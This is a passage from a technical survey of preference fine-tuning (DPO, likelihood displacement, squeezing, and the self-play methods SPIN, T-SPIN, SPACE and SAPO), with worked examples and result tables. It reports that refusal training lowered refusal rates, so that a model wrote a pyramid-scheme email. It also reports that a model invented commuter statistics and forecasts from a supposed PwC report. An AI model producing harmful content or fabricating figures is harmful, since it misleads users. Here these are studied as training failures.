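However, these are the largest drops between any two steps of a run, and the worst shifts were often brief. In OLMo-1B, "Yes" had gained 0.40 on average by step 5, but by step 25 almost all the probability was on a lower-case "no". In Gemma-2B, "No" dipped during training but ended far more likely than at the start. The experiment shows that displacement needs neither a large dataset nor long answers, but it is weaker evidence that training on one pair permanently reverses what a model says.

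Their explanation is a many-dimensional version of the example with w. A language model summarises the text so far in a list of numbers, the hidden embedding, and scores each possible next token by multiplying this list with a second one that belongs to the token. In a simplified model of training, the pair moves the hidden embedding in the direction

(vector of the chosen token) − (vector of the rejected token)

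and every other token gains or loses according to how well its own vector lines up with that direction. "No" and "Never" have much in common, including their negative meaning, and the subtraction removes what they share. In Gemma-2B, the difference between the two vectors has a length of 0.16 along the vector for "No" and 3.14 at right angles to it. The update therefore has very little to do with "No", and it may happen to suit "Yes".

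### Training to refuse that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues also looked for the effect in a realistic task, training chatbots to refuse harmful requests. They used Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most of the time. The training set had about 370 prompts from SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests, and each model generated two answers per prompt. A judge model classified each answer as a refusal or not, and the researchers preferred refusals. If both answers were refusals, or neither was, they used the reward model PairRM to pick the preferred one.

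After one pass of DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. It fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. Before training, Llama twice refused to write an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme, but after training it wrote the email.

Wrong labels are an unlikely cause. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so labeling either one as preferred was hardly a mistake. Breaking ties at random also led to similar results. The model being trained had written both answers shortly before, so on-policy sampling did not prevent the problem.

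Off-policy pairs did better here. Razin and colleagues also trained on human-labelled answers from a variety of other models, where the chosen answer was always a refusal and the rejected one always complied. The chosen answers became more likely, and the refusal rate did not collapse. These runs used a fifth of the learning rate, which may explain some of the difference, but the pairs were also different, because most of the self-generated ones contrasted one refusal with another.

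### Scoring pairs by similarity

To find the pairs responsible, Razin and colleagues derived the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. The model reads the prompt followed by the chosen answer, and one adds up the hidden embeddings from which it predicts each token of that answer. Call the sum H₊. Doing the same with the rejected answer gives H₋. The score is

CHES = H₊ · H₋ − H₊ · H₊

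where the dot multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The first term estimates how much lowering the rejected answer also lowers the chosen one. The second estimates how much the direct push on the chosen answer raises it. A high score therefore predicts a fall in the chosen answer's likelihood.

Real embeddings have thousands of entries, but this example uses two. Let H₊ = (3, 1), so that H₊ · H₊ = 10. A rejected answer with H₋ = (1, 3) gives a score of H₊ · H₋ − H₊ · H₊ = 6 − 10 = −4, while one with H₋ = (4, 2) gives 14 − 10 = 4, which makes it the risky pair.

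The formula does not estimate quality. Swapping the labels would leave the first term unchanged, and the second would use the other answer's embeddings. A low score means the pair is unlikely to cause displacement, but the pair may still be mislabelled.

The CHES score predicted displacement well in tests on UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm. For each model, Razin and colleagues took groups of 512 pairs from five points in the CHES ranking and ran DPO on each group separately. On UltraFeedback, groups with higher scores always had larger drops in the likelihood of their chosen answers. In the groups with the lowest scores, the chosen answers became more likely. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, which had earlier been suggested as a way to spot harmful pairs, did not predict displacement.

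Nearly all hidden embeddings in current models point in broadly similar directions, so a long rejected answer gets a high score just because more embeddings are added together. For the refusal data, Razin and colleagues therefore averaged the embeddings instead. As expected, pairs of two refusals or two non-refusals tended to score higher than pairs with one of each.

Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, about 18 pairs, raised the refusal rate. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but keeping more than that made refusals drop again, so the filter had to discard most of the dataset. Filtering also shortened training. At the stated batch size of 32, one pass over 18 pairs is a single update, compared with about a dozen for the full set. The shorter training may account for some of the avoided damage, but not for the rise in refusals.

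Surprisingly, the filter did not stop likelihood displacement. The chosen answers' mean log-probability still fell by 45.7 for Gemma and 27.7 for Llama, compared with 59.2 and 48.1 without the filter. The models refused more often, so the lost probability presumably went to other refusals. A model can decline a request in many ways, so the likelihood of one exact wording is a poor measure of how often it declines.

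### The squeezing effect

A rejected answer can also do damage by being too unlikely. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, describe a squeezing effect that follows from how a softmax responds to a negative gradient. Suppose the model has a separate score for each answer, and a gradient step of size η lowers the log-likelihood of a rejected answer r. The scores change by

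rejected answer: −η · (1 − p(r))

any other answer y: +η · p(y)

The second line causes the squeezing. Each of the other answers gains score in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely one increases its lead over the rest. The following table shows one step with η = 1, first when the rejected answer is one the model almost never writes, and then when it is the model's most common answer.

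| | Start | After lowering the rare answer | After lowering the usual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual answer | 70% | 80% | 60% |
| Good alternative | 20% | 14% | 28% |
| Another alternative | 9% | 6% | 11% |
| Rare answer | 1% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

The rare answer could lose at most one percentage point, yet the usual answer gains ten, most of them from the good alternative. If the usual answer is bad, training has made it more common by penalizing a mistake the model hardly ever made. Lowering the usual answer instead spreads its probability over the other answers.

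In DPO, once the chosen and rejected answers diverge, the push on a token in the chosen answer can't cancel the squeeze on a token in the rejected one, because the model predicts the two tokens from different contexts. The push would cancel these side effects exactly if each answer had its own score, but language models write one token at a time.

DPO's gradient weight does not prevent this either, because every pair starts with the same weight, no matter how unlikely its rejected answer is. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) attributes squeezing in vision-language models, which answer questions about images, to these unlikely rejected answers, or "easy negatives". The loss on these pairs is small, but the rejected answer still contributes disproportionately to the gradient.

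The abstract of *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* links the effect to off-policy DPO, where long training makes even the desired outputs less likely. Answers from people or other models often contain tokens the policy would rarely choose. A longer treatment, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), argues that on-policy DPO often works better because the model already gives its rejected answers high probability.

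The paper also tests a counterintuitive remedy, which is to train the model on both the chosen and the rejected answers before DPO. This makes the rejected answers more likely, and so more like on-policy samples, by the time DPO pushes them down. In the paper's experiments, the likelihood of other answers then fell more slowly during DPO.

### Four combinations of sources

In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025) vary the source of the chosen answer and the source of the rejected answer independently. The "3D" in the title refers to three symptoms they attribute to DPO: a drastic drop in the likelihood of rejected answers, degradation of training into merely suppressing those answers, and dispersion of probability to answers outside the dataset.

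Yan and colleagues' mathematical argument starts from the derivatives of the loss with respect to the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers. The derivative for the rejected answer is π(chosen)/π(rejected) times as large as the one for the chosen answer. As the rejected probability approaches zero, its derivative goes to infinity and the derivative for the chosen answer goes to zero. This overstates the imbalance, because a tiny absolute change in a tiny probability is a large proportional change. The derivatives with respect to the log-probabilities are equal and opposite. Yan and colleagues also find in an appendix that the gradients are of similar size at the level of single tokens.

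Their toy experiment does not depend on this argument. A small network chose among ten answers to each of four prompts, and two of the ten answers never appeared in the preference data. The chosen answers first gained probability and then lost it to the unseen ones. Yan and colleagues started answers at a probability of 0.12 to imitate on-policy data and 0.02 to imitate off-policy data. When both the chosen and the rejected answers started at 0.12, the best answer peaked at about 0.6 and the unseen answers gained little probability.

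They then trained Baichuan2 models with 13 and 33 billion parameters on mathematics problems. For on-policy data, the 33-billion-parameter model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and GPT-4 picked the best and the worst. The off-policy chosen answers were the dataset's own solutions, and the off-policy rejected answers came from a weaker model, Qwen-7B. The table shows the percentage of test answers that GPT-4 gave full marks. MATH* has 2,000 problems from the same source as the training data, and SuperCLUE-Math is a separate test of 1,072 problems.

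| Chosen / rejected | 13B, MATH* | 13B, SuperCLUE | 33B, MATH* | 33B, SuperCLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 6.0 | 46.3 | 25.7 | 79.5 |
| Baichuan / Baichuan | 7.9 | 52.8 | 29.9 | 80.2 |
| Dataset / Baichuan | 4.8 | 47.9 | 29.2 | 72.2 |
| Baichuan / Qwen | 4.3 | 41.2 | 28.2 | 74.8 |
| Dataset / Qwen | 3.2 | 39.5 | 28.6 | 80.2 |

(The averages in the paper's main table weight the two tests differently for the two models, so the separate scores are a safer guide.)

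Pairs with both answers from Baichuan did best or tied for best in every column. The advantage is large for the smaller model, but the Baichuan answers it trained on came from the larger model. The geometric mean probability of their tokens was about 40% under the smaller model and 70% under the larger one, so these answers were only roughly on-policy for the smaller model. For the larger model, fully on-policy pairs beat fully off-policy pairs by 1.3 points on MATH*, which is close to the sampling error, and tied with them on SuperCLUE.

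Pairs with mixed sources did the clearest damage to the larger model. When dataset solutions were chosen and the model's own solutions were rejected, its SuperCLUE score fell by more than seven points. Yan and colleagues call this arrangement common in industry and harmful. Each rejected solution was the worst of eight, so most of the labels were probably right. One plausible explanation is that solutions from different sources differ in style as well as correctness, and DPO can widen the margin between them by learning the style. However, the same training raised the model's MATH* score by 3.5 points.

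The chosen answers became more likely in every run except the fully on-policy one, which gave the best results. This does not fit the idea that a falling chosen likelihood is a sign of trouble. Yan and colleagues instead stress how fast the likelihood of the rejected answers falls. For the larger model, it fell by only 0.004 per token in the fully on-policy run, compared with 0.07 to 0.31 in the other three.

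Training should lower the average log-likelihood of on-policy samples. Suppose the reference model writes each of two answers half the time, and training shifts this to 80% and 20%. The log-ratios are +0.47 and −0.92, so the average log-likelihood of samples from the reference model has fallen, even if the change was an improvement. The average log-ratio over such samples is always the negative of a KL divergence, so it cannot be positive. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) recounts a version of this argument, with the conclusion that DPO inevitably lowers the chosen likelihood. That is true if the chosen answers are typical outputs of the reference model, as they roughly are after SFT on those same answers. It need not be true of chosen answers from elsewhere, and it was not true in Yan and colleagues' other runs.

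### Too unlikely or too similar

The accounts of squeezing and displacement can lead to conflicting advice. To avoid squeezing, developers should reject answers that the current model is likely to write. To avoid a high CHES score, they should reject answers that are unlike the chosen one, but two samples from the same model are often alike. Some papers still treat displacement and squeezing as the same thing. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses the two names interchangeably and traces both to negative gradients that grow quickly in directions where the loss curves sharply.

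Both conditions can hold at once. A model that sometimes complies with a harmful request and sometimes refuses can supply both answers in a good pair, and the CHES filter tended to keep such pairs. The pairs of correct and incorrect attempts in the mathematics runs of Lanchantin and colleagues have the same advantage. But such pairs get rarer as the model improves. Llama and Gemma already refused most of the time, so they could learn little from most of their self-generated pairs.

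The model readily writes the peroxide answer, so rejecting it should cause little squeezing. But that answer shares the blotting and the cold water with the human answer, so pushing it down may also push down those steps. Whether this outweighs the direct upward push on the human answer depends on the model's embeddings, and this is true even if the label is wrong.

The evidence is less settled on how much of the harm comes from single pairs. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) compares one gradient step on a single pair with one step on many pairs. The single-pair step raised the chosen answer and lowered the rejected one, and it also raised answers similar in meaning to the chosen one. With many pairs, these spillovers could interfere with each other and lower chosen answers. Razin and colleagues saw displacement when training on a single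 pair, but they took up to 100 steps and used one-token answers. In their theory, other pairs can also make displacement worse, most obviously when the chosen answer to one prompt is the rejected answer to another.

### Keeping the chosen answer likely

The most common remedy adds an SFT term to the loss, so that training also raises the chosen answer's likelihood directly:

loss = DPO loss − γ · log π(chosen)

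The second term keeps pushing up the chosen answer's likelihood however large the margin gets. In the refusal experiment of Razin and colleagues, it turned the fall in the chosen answers' log-probability into a rise of 20.2 for Gemma and 28.6 for Llama, and it prevented the drop in refusals. The CHES filter raised the refusal rate further, even though the chosen answers still lost likelihood. Keeping particular refusals likely was less useful than training on pairs that show the difference between refusing and complying.

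DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, applies a penalty only if the chosen output becomes less likely than under the reference model. Flex-DPO, from Yan and colleagues, uses a smaller β for the rejected answer than for the chosen one. With values of 0.08 and 0.1, respectively, the larger model's score rose from 29.9% to 30.1% on MATH* and from 80.2% to 81.2% on SuperCLUE, but these gains are within the noise. In a poetry task, performance got worse again when the β for rejected answers was too small, probably because training then resembles plain SFT.

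More recent methods control the likelihoods well but affect quality less. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL penalty behind DPO with a different measure of drift. The likelihood of chosen answers fell less with its method, SquaredPO, than with DPO, for a Llama model on summarisation and a small Qwen model on UltraFeedback, and the difference grew during training. On MT-Bench, a chat test graded by a language model, SquaredPO was slightly better than DPO at coding, worse on science and technology questions, and about the same on the rest.

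*ACPO* (2026) reports a similar separation between likelihoods and margins in vision-language models. Under DPO, the chosen answers' implicit reward rose early on and then sank to about +2, while the rejected answers' fell to −25. With ACPO's asymmetric constraints, the chosen reward did not sink, and the final margin was almost the same. DPO's final chosen reward of about +2 still means that the chosen answers were more likely than under the reference model, so this would not count as displacement by Razin and colleagues' definition.

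*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) finds that the probability of chosen answers hardly declines under DPO with an SFT term, but it did not repeat the training without the term, so it cannot show that the term was responsible. It also cites a comparison by Li (2026) in which none of 20 DPO variants beat plain DPO after a correction for multiple tests. Such a correction can hide small improvements, but the result is hard to reconcile with the view that displacement is a serious problem in most preference training.

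Removing the negative gradient would be an overreaction. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates the contributions of the chosen and rejected answers at different points in a DPO run. On prompts unlike the training data, lowering the rejected answers hindered improvement early in the run but contributed to it later. The paper suggests that this later contribution may partly explain why DPO generalises better than SFT.

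Keeping the chosen answer's probability from falling should matter most in tasks with few right answers. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which DPO tended to make models worse at mathematics and reasoning, and notes that these tasks have few correct answers for the displaced probability to move to. Even in these tasks, the chosen answer's likelihood doesn't perfectly predict performance, since Baichuan's mathematics improved most in the one run where the chosen solutions became less likely.

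## Self-play fine-tuning: every self-generated answer is rejected

Yan and colleagues paired dataset solutions with the solutions from their own model that GPT-4 judged worst, and got mixed results. Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) also pairs dataset answers with the model's own, but without a judge. In *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) pair every answer in an SFT dataset with one that the model has just written to the same prompt, and always treat the dataset's answer as chosen and the model's as rejected.

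Self-play fine-tuning was designed to get more out of an SFT dataset after further SFT had stopped helping, without the expense of new preference labels. It worked in the original experiments, and several later methods are meant to make it more stable.

### A game between two versions of one model

Chen and colleagues describe SPIN as a game between two versions of the same model. The main player is the version in training, which gives each answer y a score f(y) and is trained to score the dataset's answers above the opponent's. The opponent is the version from the end of the previous round, and its goal is to write answers that the main player cannot distinguish from the dataset's.

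If the main player maximised the average difference in scores, it could increase that difference without limit by driving the scores of the model's answers towards minus infinity. Chen and colleagues therefore use the logistic loss, −log σ of the difference, which falls more and more slowly as the difference grows.

The opponent then needs an update. Its new version should write answers with high scores, minus a KL penalty of strength λ for moving away from its old version, π_t. This is the same problem as in the derivation of DPO and has the same kind of solution, π_t(y) · e^(f(y)/λ) / Z. If the score has the form f(y) = λ log( π(y) / π_t(y) ), that solution is π itself. A main player that has learned to tell the two sources apart is then already the improved opponent, and a single training run updates both players:

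SPIN loss = −log σ( λ log( π(y) / π_t(y) ) − λ log( π(y′) / π_t(y′) ) )

Here y comes from the dataset and y′ from π_t. This is the DPO loss with λ in place of β and a reference model that changes every round.

In each round, the current model writes one answer per prompt and then trains for two passes over the resulting pairs. The new model becomes both the opponent and the reference for the next round. From the second round on, Chen and colleagues also kept the previous round's samples, so half of the rejected answers came from an older checkpoint.

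### Where training should stop

The main theorem assumes that some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the dataset's distribution exactly. If the current model already matches that distribution, its parameters minimise the loss and training stops. If it does not, another policy has a lower loss for some value of λ. Training therefore aims to match the dataset, which, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, also limits how well the model can perform.

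A second theorem gives the exact minimiser of the logistic loss, if the model can represent it:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · ( p_data(y) / π_t(y) )^(1/λ)

With λ = 1, the two factors of π_t cancel and the model reaches the dataset's distribution in one round. The experiments used 0.1 in every round but the last, which makes the exponent 10. Suppose there are only two answers to the question about the wine stain, the dataset advises salt 60% of the time and peroxide 40%, and the model starts at 50% each. The formula gives these probabilities for the salt answer:

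| | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| After round 1 | 98.3% | 60% | 52.0% |
| After round 2 | 0.0% | 60% | 53.6% |

Each round of exact minimisation multiplies the gap between the model's log-odds and the dataset's by 1 − 1/λ, which is −9 when λ = 0.1. Repeated rounds converge to the dataset's distribution only if λ is above 0.5, so the first theorem identifies a point where training would stop but does not show that training gets there. Chen and colleagues recommend a larger λ as the model approaches the data. In practice, a small learning rate and only two passes over the data probably keep each round well short of the exact minimum.

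### Results by round

Chen and colleagues started with a version of Mistral-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, that had already gone through SFT on UltraChat200k, a set of 200,000 dialogues. They took 50,000 prompts from the same set. Their main measure was the average score on the six tests of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which include GSM8K (school mathematics) and TruthfulQA. The DPO row shows a model trained from the same starting model on about 62,000 pairs that GPT-4 had rated.

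| | Leaderboard average | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 58.14 | 26.76 | 43.73 | 5.94 |
| One more pass of SFT | 57.23 | 25.85 | 44.39 | – |
| DPO on rated pairs | 61.31 | 33.43 | 55.19 | – |
| SPIN, round 1 | 60.80 | 35.10 | 49.18 | 6.46 |
| SPIN, round 2 | 62.12 | 35.78 | 55.17 | 6.65 |
| SPIN, round 3 | 62.97 | 38.06 | 54.91 | 6.78 |
| SPIN, round 4 | 63.16 | 38.97 | 54.90 | – |

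Without any preference labels, SPIN came close to DPO after one round and passed it after two. More passes over the first round's pairs never matched the performance of round 2, so fresh samples mattered. This fits the controlled comparisons of fresh and stale samples.

The comparison with DPO is narrow because five of the six leaderboard tests are multiple-choice and measure little of what people want from a chatbot's writing. The rated pairs also contained something that SPIN had not learned, since running DPO on them after the last round of SPIN raised the average score to 64.05 and the TruthfulQA score to 60.07.

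Chen and colleagues take the shrinking gains from round to round as a sign that the model was nearing its limit. But they cut the learning rate to a fifth of its earlier value for the last two rounds and raised λ from 0.1 to 5 in the last round, and either change alone would make the gains smaller.

The labels were probably right most of the time. Although the paper describes the chosen answers as human, the dialogues in UltraChat came from OpenAI's commercial models, which a seven-billion-parameter model could rarely match. One prompt asks how commuters in Southampton travel. The dataset's answer includes a disclaimer about lacking current figures and lists buses as historically the most popular option. The starting model's answer was that 55% drive, 23% use public transport, 12% cycle and 10% walk. Rejecting that answer without checking it does no harm, and a later version of the model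 left the percentages out.

But the habit returned on another prompt. When asked about economic growth in the town of Horsham, the model after round 3 quoted growth forecasts to one decimal place from a supposed PwC report, whereas the dataset's answer again said that it had no data.

### When the label becomes a coin toss

SPIN's rule of always rejecting the model's own answer becomes less accurate as the model improves. Once the model matches the dataset, the chosen and rejected answers are independent draws from the same distribution. Any judge, whatever its preferences, would then prefer the chosen answer half the time, ties aside. The error rate e is therefore 0.5, which makes the training signal (1 − 2e) · g zero.

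SPIN can make a model's answers worse when the model is already better than its dataset. Suppose half of the dataset's answers to the wine-stain question mention testing an inside seam first, while the model mentions it 80% of the time. In 40% of pairs, the rejected answer includes the test and the chosen one does not. The reverse is true in 10%, and the other pairs are tied on this point. SPIN's loss therefore falls as the model mentions the test less often. If mentioning the test makes an answer better, four out of five of the pairs that differ have the wrong label.

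When the model's answers can't be told apart from the dataset's, training should do nothing on average. But Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue in *Triplets Better Than Pairs* that the loss stops constraining the policy, and they blame this for SPIN's unstable later rounds. If the model's answer y′ is the same as the dataset's answer y, the two log-ratios in the loss cancel, and the loss is −log σ(0) ≈ 0.693 whatever the policy, so every policy is optimal.

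The argument is correct for two identical answers. But two draws from the same distribution are seldom identical, and for long answers they almost never are. Take two different answers, a and b. If the model matches the dataset, the pair with a chosen and b rejected is exactly as common as the pair with the labels swapped. A policy with a margin of m in favour of a has a margin of −m on the swapped pair, so its average loss over the two is

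½ · [ −log σ(m) ] + ½ · [ −log σ(−m) ]

| Margin m | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.693 | 0.813 | 1.127 | 2.507 |

This follows from Jensen's inequality. The average value of a convex function is at least its value at the average point, and the average margin m here is zero, so the average loss is at least 0.693. Because the logistic loss is strictly convex, the average equals 0.693 only if m is zero for every pair. Every answer must then have the same log-ratio, and that log-ratio must be zero because probabilities sum to one. The current policy is therefore the only minimum.

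Chen and colleagues had already used the same symmetry and inequality in an appendix to prove that the current policy is a minimum. If the loss is strictly convex, that minimum is the only one. The objection does apply to some losses that their theorem allows. With the linear loss 1 − m, the average is 1 for every margin, so any policy is optimal. With the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), the average is also 1 as long as the margin stays between −1 and 1. However, both groups used the logistic loss in their experiments.

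Real training has a related problem because it uses a finite set of pairs. A prompt usually appears with answer a chosen and answer b rejected but never the reverse, so nothing in the data keeps the margin at zero. The loss can keep falling while the model memorises arbitrary labels. Averaging over a batch of 64 pairs reduces the noise in an update to an eighth of a single pair's, but the remaining noise can still make the model drift over hundreds of updates. SPIN may well be unstable near the dataset's distribution, but the cause would be noise, which smaller steps or more sampled pairs per prompt would reduce without a new loss function.

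### T-SPIN: a third answer and no reference model

Wang and colleagues' own remedy, triplet-based self-play fine-tuning (T-SPIN), makes two changes to the loss. It adds a third answer, y₀, which the initial model wrote before the first round, and it drops the reference model:

T-SPIN loss = −log σ( α log π(y) − α log π(y′) ) − w · log σ( α log π(y′) − α log π(y₀) )

The first term ranks the dataset's answer above the current sample y′, as in SPIN. The second ranks y′ above the initial model's sample y₀. Even if y′ is as good as the dataset's answer, it should still be better than y₀, so the second term still provides a training signal. The experiments used α = 1 and w = 0.1, except in the first round, where w = 0 because y′ and y₀ come from the same model.

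T-SPIN removes the reference model by changing the opponent's objective. SPIN penalises the opponent for moving away from its previous version, while T-SPIN rewards it for entropy, that is, for spreading its probability over many answers. The best opponent then gives each answer y a probability proportional to e^(f(y)/α), and the matching score is α log π(y).

T-SPIN rejects the current sample in one comparison and chooses it in another, but the rejection has much more weight. When all three answers are equally likely, the update raises the dataset's answer with a weight of 0.5, lowers the current sample with a weight of 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45, and lowers the initial sample with a weight of 0.05.

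Dropping the reference model also removes SPIN's stopping point. Suppose the dataset and the model both give one answer 80% of the time and another 20%. Pairs in which the common answer is chosen and the rare one rejected are as frequent as the reverse, so by the argument above the loss is lowest when the two scores are equal. SPIN's scores are log-ratios, so equal scores leave the policy at 80% and 20%. T-SPIN's first term uses log-likelihoods as scores, so equal scores mean 50% each. If the initial model gave each answer half the time, the second term moves the minimum only to 54% and 46%.

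The paper has no equivalent of SPIN's theorem on when training stops, and in this example training would not stop at the policy that matches the data. With limited training, the policy may not drift that far, so the effect may be small in practice.

### Rewarded but still unlikely

Wang and colleagues have a better-supported reason for dropping the reference. They tracked log-likelihoods during SPIN training on Chen and colleagues' starting model, which they call Zephyr-7B. In the first round, the dataset's answers were more likely than the model's samples. In rounds 2 and 3, the dataset's answers were less likely, although their implicit rewards were higher. Nearly half of the round 2 examples they examined showed this mismatch. Under T-SPIN, the dataset's answers remained more likely in all three rounds.

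This is the familiar gap between implicit reward and likelihood, and it doesn't necessarily mean that the model writes badly. A model's samples are likely under that model because they are drawn from its own distribution.

The finding also weakens the paper's first argument. If the model matched the dataset, dataset answers and the model's samples would have the same average log-likelihood at the start of a round. A persistent difference suggests that the chosen answers still had an advantage over the samples, so something else probably caused the problems in SPIN's later rounds.

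### How much T-SPIN gains

Wang and colleagues trained with 50,000 dataset answers for five rounds and averaged the results of ten tests. They compared this average with that of SFT on all 200,000 answers.

| | Zephyr-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.56 | 42.51 |
| SFT, 200,000 answers | 42.01 | 44.17 |
| SPIN, best round | 41.14 | 42.60 |
| SPIN, round 5 | 40.62 | 42.32 |
| T-SPIN, round 2 | 42.56 | 43.32 |
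| T-SPIN, round 5 | 43.47 | 45.02 |

T-SPIN improved in every round on both models. SPIN peaked in round 3 on Zephyr and in round 1 on Mistral. Chen and colleagues had seen no decline over four rounds, but they reused older samples and took much smaller steps towards the end, which may explain some of the difference.

Adding the second term to the loss and removing the reference model both seem to help. Without the second term, T-SPIN scored 41.79 on Zephyr in round 5, still above SPIN. When the second term was kept but the reference model was restored, T-SPIN did worse than the full method in every round.

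About 88% of T-SPIN's gain on Zephyr came from two of the ten tests. GSM8K rose from 25.85 to 40.67, and IFEval, which checks whether an answer obeys instructions such as a minimum length, rose from 2.76 to 31.08. The starting IFEval score is strangely low. Zephyr-7B is Mistral-7B after SFT on chat data, and Mistral-7B scored 23.63 without that training. Zephyr's average score also started about four points below Mistral-7B's. T-SPIN raised it to about one point above Mistral-7B's, so much of the gain may come from recovering abilities that the SFT had suppressed.

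The paper claims that T-SPIN matches SFT with only 25% of the annotated data. On Zephyr, that figure covers only the last stage of training. The model had already gone through SFT on the full UltraChat200k, so the 50,000 answers used for T-SPIN were a quarter of the data it had already trained on. The test on Mistral-7B is cleaner and supports the claim, though T-SPIN took four rounds to overtake SFT and led by 0.85 points after five.

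The second term assumes that a later version of the model writes better answers than the first one did. The paper gives a supporting example. When asked for a thank-you card to an organisation that had helped in a crisis, the initial model produced ten questions about the organisation, while the model after five rounds wrote a passable letter. But nobody checks this assumption for each prompt, and a model that improves on average can get worse on some prompts. DITTO, a method from 2024, relies more heavily on the same assumption by ranking answers from later checkpoints above answers from earlier ones.

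### SPACE: judging each answer separately

Several of the same researchers also proposed a different remedy. The method of Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SPACE*, keeps the reference model but gives up the comparison between two answers. It borrows from noise-contrastive estimation, a statistical technique that learns a distribution by learning to tell real data from artificial noise. The noise here is the model's own output. With r(u) = log( π(u) / π_t(u) ) and as many samples as dataset answers, the loss is

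SPACE loss = −log σ( r(y) ) − log σ( −r(y′) )

σ(r(u)) is the estimated probability that answer u came from the dataset. If training has made an answer twice as likely as under π_t, that estimate is two thirds.

SPIN's loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. Log-ratios of +1 for the dataset's answer and −1 for the sample therefore give the same SPIN loss as −9 and −11. The SPACE loss is 0.63 in the first case and 9.0 in the second, where the dataset's answer has become far less likely. SPACE therefore works against likelihood displacement much as an added SFT term does.

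Wang and colleagues found displacement in SPIN. During the first round, the implicit reward of dataset answers fell, and the margin grew only because the samples' reward fell faster. Under SPACE, the dataset answers' reward rose in the first round and hovered near zero in the next two, while the samples' reward fell in all three.

Wang and colleagues prove that the loss is lowest when the policy equals the dataset's distribution, whatever model wrote the samples, and that a policy that has reached that distribution stays there. The first guarantee is stronger than what SPIN offers at λ = 0.1, where exact minimisation overshoots, but by Chen and colleagues' formula, SPIN with λ = 1 has the same minimum. SPIN with the logistic loss already has the second guarantee. Wang and colleagues count it as an advantage over SPIN because they again treat matching distributions as if they meant identical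 answers.

When the two answers are identical, SPIN has no gradient, while the SPACE loss becomes −log σ(r) − log σ(−r), which is lowest at r = 0 and so tends to keep the answer near its previous likelihood. When the answers are two different draws, the first SPACE update raises one and lowers the other with equal weight, as SPIN does with λ = 1, so SPACE gets no more information than SPIN from a randomly assigned label.

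On Mistral-7B, SPACE raised the average over ten tests from 48.42 to 50.18 in the first round and 52.43 in the fifth. SPIN's best round reached 49.33. On Zephyr-7B, SPACE raised the average from 44.88 to 49.00, while SPIN's best was 48.25. Some of the ten tests differ from those used for T-SPIN, so the averages are not comparable across the two papers. On Mistral-7B, which had not been trained on the data before, SPACE with 50,000 dataset answers also beat SFT with 200,000.

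The lead on Zephyr is within the normal variation between runs. SPIN's IFEval score on that model after five rounds is 22.88 in the T-SPIN paper and 11.75 in the SPACE paper, although both describe nearly the same set-up. That difference alone changes a ten-test average by about 1.1 points. The 3.1-point lead on Mistral is harder to explain by variation between runs.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether SPACE benefits from more than one rejected sample per dataset answer. The first-round average was 50.18 with one sample, 51.25 with three and 51.06 with seven. By the third round the extra samples no longer helped, and the averages were 51.83, 51.83 and 51.75. Generation and training took 18 hours per round with seven samples, compared with four hours with one. As with SPIN, new samples from an improved model were more useful than many samples from the same model.

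### SAPO: rejecting a partly rewritten answer

In *Self-Augmented Preference Optimization* (SAPO), Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024) change the rejected text. They split a dataset answer at random into a beginning, a middle and an end. A model then writes a new middle of up to 256 tokens from the prompt and the beginning. The rejected answer consists of the original beginning, the new middle and the original end.

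The model that writes these passages is a running average of recent versions of the policy and lags a few updates behind the current one. Its outputs go into a replay buffer, which holds 2,000 pairs and discards the oldest first. Training draws pairs from the buffer at random. Sampling and training can therefore alternate in small steps, without generating a whole dataset before each round.

The rule about labels is the same as SPIN's, but it may be right more often. The model writes the new middle without seeing the end that will follow it, so the joined text can contradict or repeat itself. The chosen answers also came from a preference dataset in which GPT-4 Turbo had assessed answers from several models. On the other hand, the two answers share much of their text, and Razin and colleagues' work on displacement suggests that such similar pairs are risky. (Half of the SAPO experiments used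 odds ratio preference optimization, or ORPO, whose loss includes an SFT term that should offset this.)

With the DPO loss and Llama-3-8B, SAPO averaged 65.21 on the Open LLM Leaderboard, compared with 64.38 for SPIN and 63.26 for DPO on the dataset's own pairs. With Mistral-7B, SAPO and SPIN scored nearly the same, at 64.68 and 64.57. On AlpacaEval 2, SPIN had the higher length-controlled win rate with Llama (14.9% to 9.7% under ORPO), while SAPO had the higher one with Mistral. The training data had only about 7,600 entries.

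Yin and colleagues also compared SAPO, in its ORPO version on Llama, with two variants:

| | Leaderboard average | IFEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAPO | 67.36 | 50.39 | 7.45 |
| Whole answers instead of rewritten middles | 67.18 | 52.00 | 7.32 |
| On-policy samples | 65.97 | 36.73 | 7.49 |

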